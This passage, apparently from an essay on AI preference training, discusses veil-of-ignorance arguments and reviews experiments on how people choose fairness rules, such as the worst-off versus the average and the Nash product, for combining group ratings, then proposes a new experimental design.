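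The three arguments do not carry over well to preference training when used as premises. They assume that the parties bind themselves permanently and that everyone in their society then complies. Raters and most users do neither. A developer therefore cannot argue that people behind a veil would choose the worst-group objective for fear of being unable to keep their promise as members of group B. The arguments fit better when a public agency imposes a model on people, but in that case, like the maximin argument, they support secure rights and a decent minimum rather than a formula for combining ratings.

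The arguments can serve as ordinary tests of legitimacy without a veil or a promise. However the developer arrived at a rule, we can ask whether the people who lose by it could accept it once they understood it, whether it depends on their not knowing about it, and whether it still works when they pursue their own interests. Their actual answers matter because, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls, a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. A developer therefore can't settle group B's complaint by saying that its members would have agreed to P.

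People who know their place may refuse a rule simply because it disadvantages them. Group A could refuse Q and group B could refuse P, but the developer must still release something. The developer should therefore ask people for their reasons as well as their votes. A preference for short answers is no reason for a majority to give way, but a patient whose symptoms the model misreads, and whose clinic uses nothing else, has a serious objection even if only one patient in a thousand can make it.

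## What people choose behind an experimental veil

Harsanyi thought that rational people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the highest average utility, and Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. Researchers have tested such predictions by asking people to choose without knowing their own place in a game or dilemma. The results seem to conflict, largely because the experiments offered different options.

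### An AI assistant for unequal fields

Weidinger and colleagues ran the best-known test involving AI, at DeepMind. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with some players in dense fields and others in sparse ones. The other three players were computer-controlled, though in most of the studies the researchers presented them as people. An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose a principle for it instead of judging its actions one by one. The choice was between helping the most disadvantaged players and collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others found out afterwards.

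Participants expected a bonus for every tree from their own field. Because a computer assigned the fields at random, someone behind the veil could expect to earn more on average under the maximising principle. Yet Gabriel and McKee (2023) report in *How can we build human values into AI?* that almost 75% of participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. Their figure for participants who knew their field is unclear. In the chart's description, it is almost 25%, but the bar is about half the height of the one for participants behind the veil.

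The paper reports the effect of the veil as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a 50% share to about 72%.

| Study | Participants recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3. Played as a video game | 891 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
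| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect | |

Gabriel and McKee describe the pattern as consistent across all five studies, but the fifth is an exception. Its participants still saw bar charts of what each player would get, but not the verbal descriptions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start thinking morally about a principle. The word "disadvantaged" may also have attracted sympathy, in which case a developer could influence the result by rewording the options. The fifth study was small, so it may have missed a real effect.

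In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and two measures of political orientation accounted for 2.5% and 1.0%. Whether participants mentioned fairness or equality when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, not by making them fear getting a bad field.

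I am less sure about their motives. Participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged may call it fair whatever the original motive. In the fourth study, the veil changed people's choices but had no clear effect on how often they mentioned fairness. In the fifth, it changed how often they mentioned fairness but had no clear effect on their choices. Participants also had little to fear, because the most anyone could earn from the harvest was £1.50, whereas Rawls's maximin argument is about risks that people could hardly accept.

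The researchers also tested whether people kept to their choices. After the game, they gave each participant a field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more from maximising. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen maximising and would now have gained from switching, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

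This is some evidence for Rawls's idea that people could go on endorsing what they chose behind the veil. But everyone in the 66% and 30% comparison had started in a sparse field, and those who knew this may have chosen to help the worst-off because it benefited them. If so, they were following their own interests both times, and their switching is weak evidence about the veil's effect. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to their principle, yet about a third of the veil group still gave theirs up.

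### A floor under the average

The political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered people more options in the experiments behind their book *Choosing Justice* (1992). According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), groups of five students from Poland, Canada and the United States chose among four rules for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

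Each student first practised alone, choosing a rule and then drawing an income class at random. The experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of the income drawn and showed what the student would have earned under the other rules. Each group then had to agree unanimously on one rule for higher stakes, without knowing the possible distributions. If it could not agree, a random draw settled the payments.

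Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents playing the students. The table shows how many groups chose each rule, including in two further tests with different underlying models.

| | Students | AI agents, main test | AI agents, Chinese models | AI agents, US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest floor | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
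| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The students' favourite, a mixed rule, is close to what Rawls called restricted utility. Of the 34 groups, only one chose the rule most like the worst-group objective, and only one chose the rule most like the average objective. The need for unanimity may have favoured the mixed rule, which is an obvious compromise between people who want a high floor and people who want a high average.

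The last two columns show a reason not to replace human participants with AI agents, even though agents are cheaper and agree more often. Groups of agents built on Chinese models chose the highest floor 14 times, compared with 4 times for US models. When the agents' character descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 when the descriptions were in English. A developer could therefore change which rule seemed to have support by choosing the model and the language.

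### When the veil favours the greater number

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found what looks like the opposite of the DeepMind result. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, so pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living, and said what they would want for themselves. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than participants who had not done the exercise.

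The exercise also affected a decision about real money. Marketplace (2020) describes a choice between donating $200 to cure two people in India of blindness and donating it to cure one American. Participants who had first imagined a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

Working through the odds might have changed people's judgments even if their reasoning wasn't impartial. To test this, Huang and colleagues used a dilemma about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger. One group imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people. The other imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which required similar arithmetic but was not impartial. The group given equal chances was more willing to have the car save the pedestrians.

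In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked participants during the pandemic who should get a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whichever patient got the ventilator would live to 80. Imagining an even chance of being either patient made participants more willing to save the younger one. The effect was largest among older participants, who otherwise opposed saving the younger patient.

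These results support Harsanyi less than they appear to, because the dilemmas did not make people choose between the average and the worst-off. In the trolley dilemma, someone dies either way, so the maximin rule gives a tie, and its lexical version favours saving the five. In the ventilator dilemma, both objectives favour saving the younger patient. Saving the older patient gives lives of 80 and 25 years, while saving the younger one gives lives of 65 and 80, which is a higher average (72.5 years to 52.5) and a longer shortest life (65 years to 25).

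The harvesting game made people choose between raising the total and helping the worst-off, with no option that combined the two. Someone who wanted a high average with a decent floor could have chosen that in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment. The same person might have helped the worst-off in the harvesting game, as the closest option, and saved the five in the trolley dilemma. The three sets of results may therefore reflect much the same values, though nobody has shown that they do. The stakes also ranged from a bonus of at most £1.50, where giving up some expected money to be fair is easy, to people's lives.

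### Which compromise people prefer

A developer combining ratings is usually not one of the people in the dispute. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, put participants in a similar position, without a veil. Participants saw three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

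| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the benefits favours proposal 2. Multiplying them, a rule called the Nash product, favours proposal 3, because one very small benefit sharply lowers the product. When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product. Moore and colleagues also found a strong preference for the product over maximising the smallest benefit.

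A developer could use the product of the groups' scores as a training rule. If groups A and B were the same size, this rule would choose Q, because 7 × 6 is 42 and 10 × 2 is 20. A weighted version raises each group's score to the power of its population share before multiplying. With group B at 20% of the population, it chooses P, by about 7.2 to 6.8, and it switches to Q once group B reaches about a quarter. Multiplying all of group B's scores by 10 would not change either choice, so the developer would not need to know whether a point means the same in both groups. The developer would still need a meaningful zero point for each group's scores, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change the choice. If we add 10 to group B's scores in the equal-sized case, P wins by 120 to 112.

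The question's wording may have increased support for the product, though, because people can think an option is the best compromise without thinking it is the best policy. All participants were U.S. adults, and they compared benefits in units such as dollars, days and years of life, which are far easier to compare than reward scores.

### What a popular choice can justify

These experiments show what people choose, not whether the choice is right. Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* that a dominant choice behind the veil can still be evidence for a moral judgment, provided the veil is effective and robust. This condition seems sensible, and the fifth DeepMind study gives some reason to doubt that the harvesting result meets it.

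Participants in these experiments also know their own values and attitudes to risk, which Rawls's veil would hide, and they don't have to live with their choices after the session. Huang and colleagues gave people exact odds and asked what they would want for themselves, which is closer to Harsanyi's version of the veil. A Rawlsian could say that none of the experiments tested Rawls's theory.

In a survey of the literature, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they have as a social planner deciding for others. A developer is more like the planner. The survey also found that people care a great deal about why incomes differ. They might likewise sympathise more with a group whose dialect a model misreads than with one that is hard to please, even if both have the same group reward.

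In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call their experiments a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in the United Kingdom, and say that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods. They still think that giving priority to the worst-off is a good starting point. Their paper also recommends testing mixed rules, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results suggest that many people would prefer one.

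### An experiment on rules for combining ratings

Recent studies have asked people about other choices in AI. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked people in four countries to choose between AI systems with different traits for medical, financial or educational use. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 814 people in the United States compared three ways of writing AI policy. Neither these studies nor the veil experiments asked people to choose a rule for combining conflicting ratings of a model's outputs.

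Researchers running such an experiment cannot assign people a dialect or a taste for short answers the way they can assign them a sparse field. They could instead assign jobs that need different kinds of answers. Group A might answer many quick questions under time pressure, while group B explained a few decisions in detail. Everyone would use the same model and earn more if it helped them more.

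The researchers would first ask people doing each job to compare outputs, and then use the comparisons to train a model under each rule. Trial runs would show how much people in each job earned with each model. Suppose the earnings matched the scores of P and Q:

| | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective (model P) | £10 | £2 | £8.40 |
| Average with a £3 floor | £9.25 | £3 | £8.00 |
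| Worst-group objective (model Q) | £7 | £6 | £6.80 |

New participants would read how each rule works, see examples of the outputs that raters had disagreed about, and choose a rule. A quarter would already know their job. Another quarter would know only that they had an 80% chance of joining group A, like Harsanyi's chooser, who knows the odds. Another would know that there were two groups but not their sizes, which is a little closer to Rawls. The rest would choose for other people and earn a fixed fee, like a developer. With about 390 people in each quarter, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% support for a rule in one quarter and 60% in another.

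Further versions could test points that the arguments in earlier sections depend on. Group B could be 1% of participants instead of 20%. People could keep one job throughout or draw a new one every round, so that losses fell on different people. Wrong advice could cost someone their whole payment instead of a few pence. The researchers should also vary the descriptions of the rules, since wording may have had a large effect in the harvesting game. After the first round of work, participants would choose again for real money, this time knowing their job.

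Paying participants puts both groups' outcomes on the same scale, which developers usually can't do. An experiment could therefore show half of the participants group rewards instead of earnings and warn them that a point might not mean the same thing in both groups. If support for the worst-group objective were much lower in that half, a developer could not use the choices of people who saw earnings to defend training on the lowest group reward.
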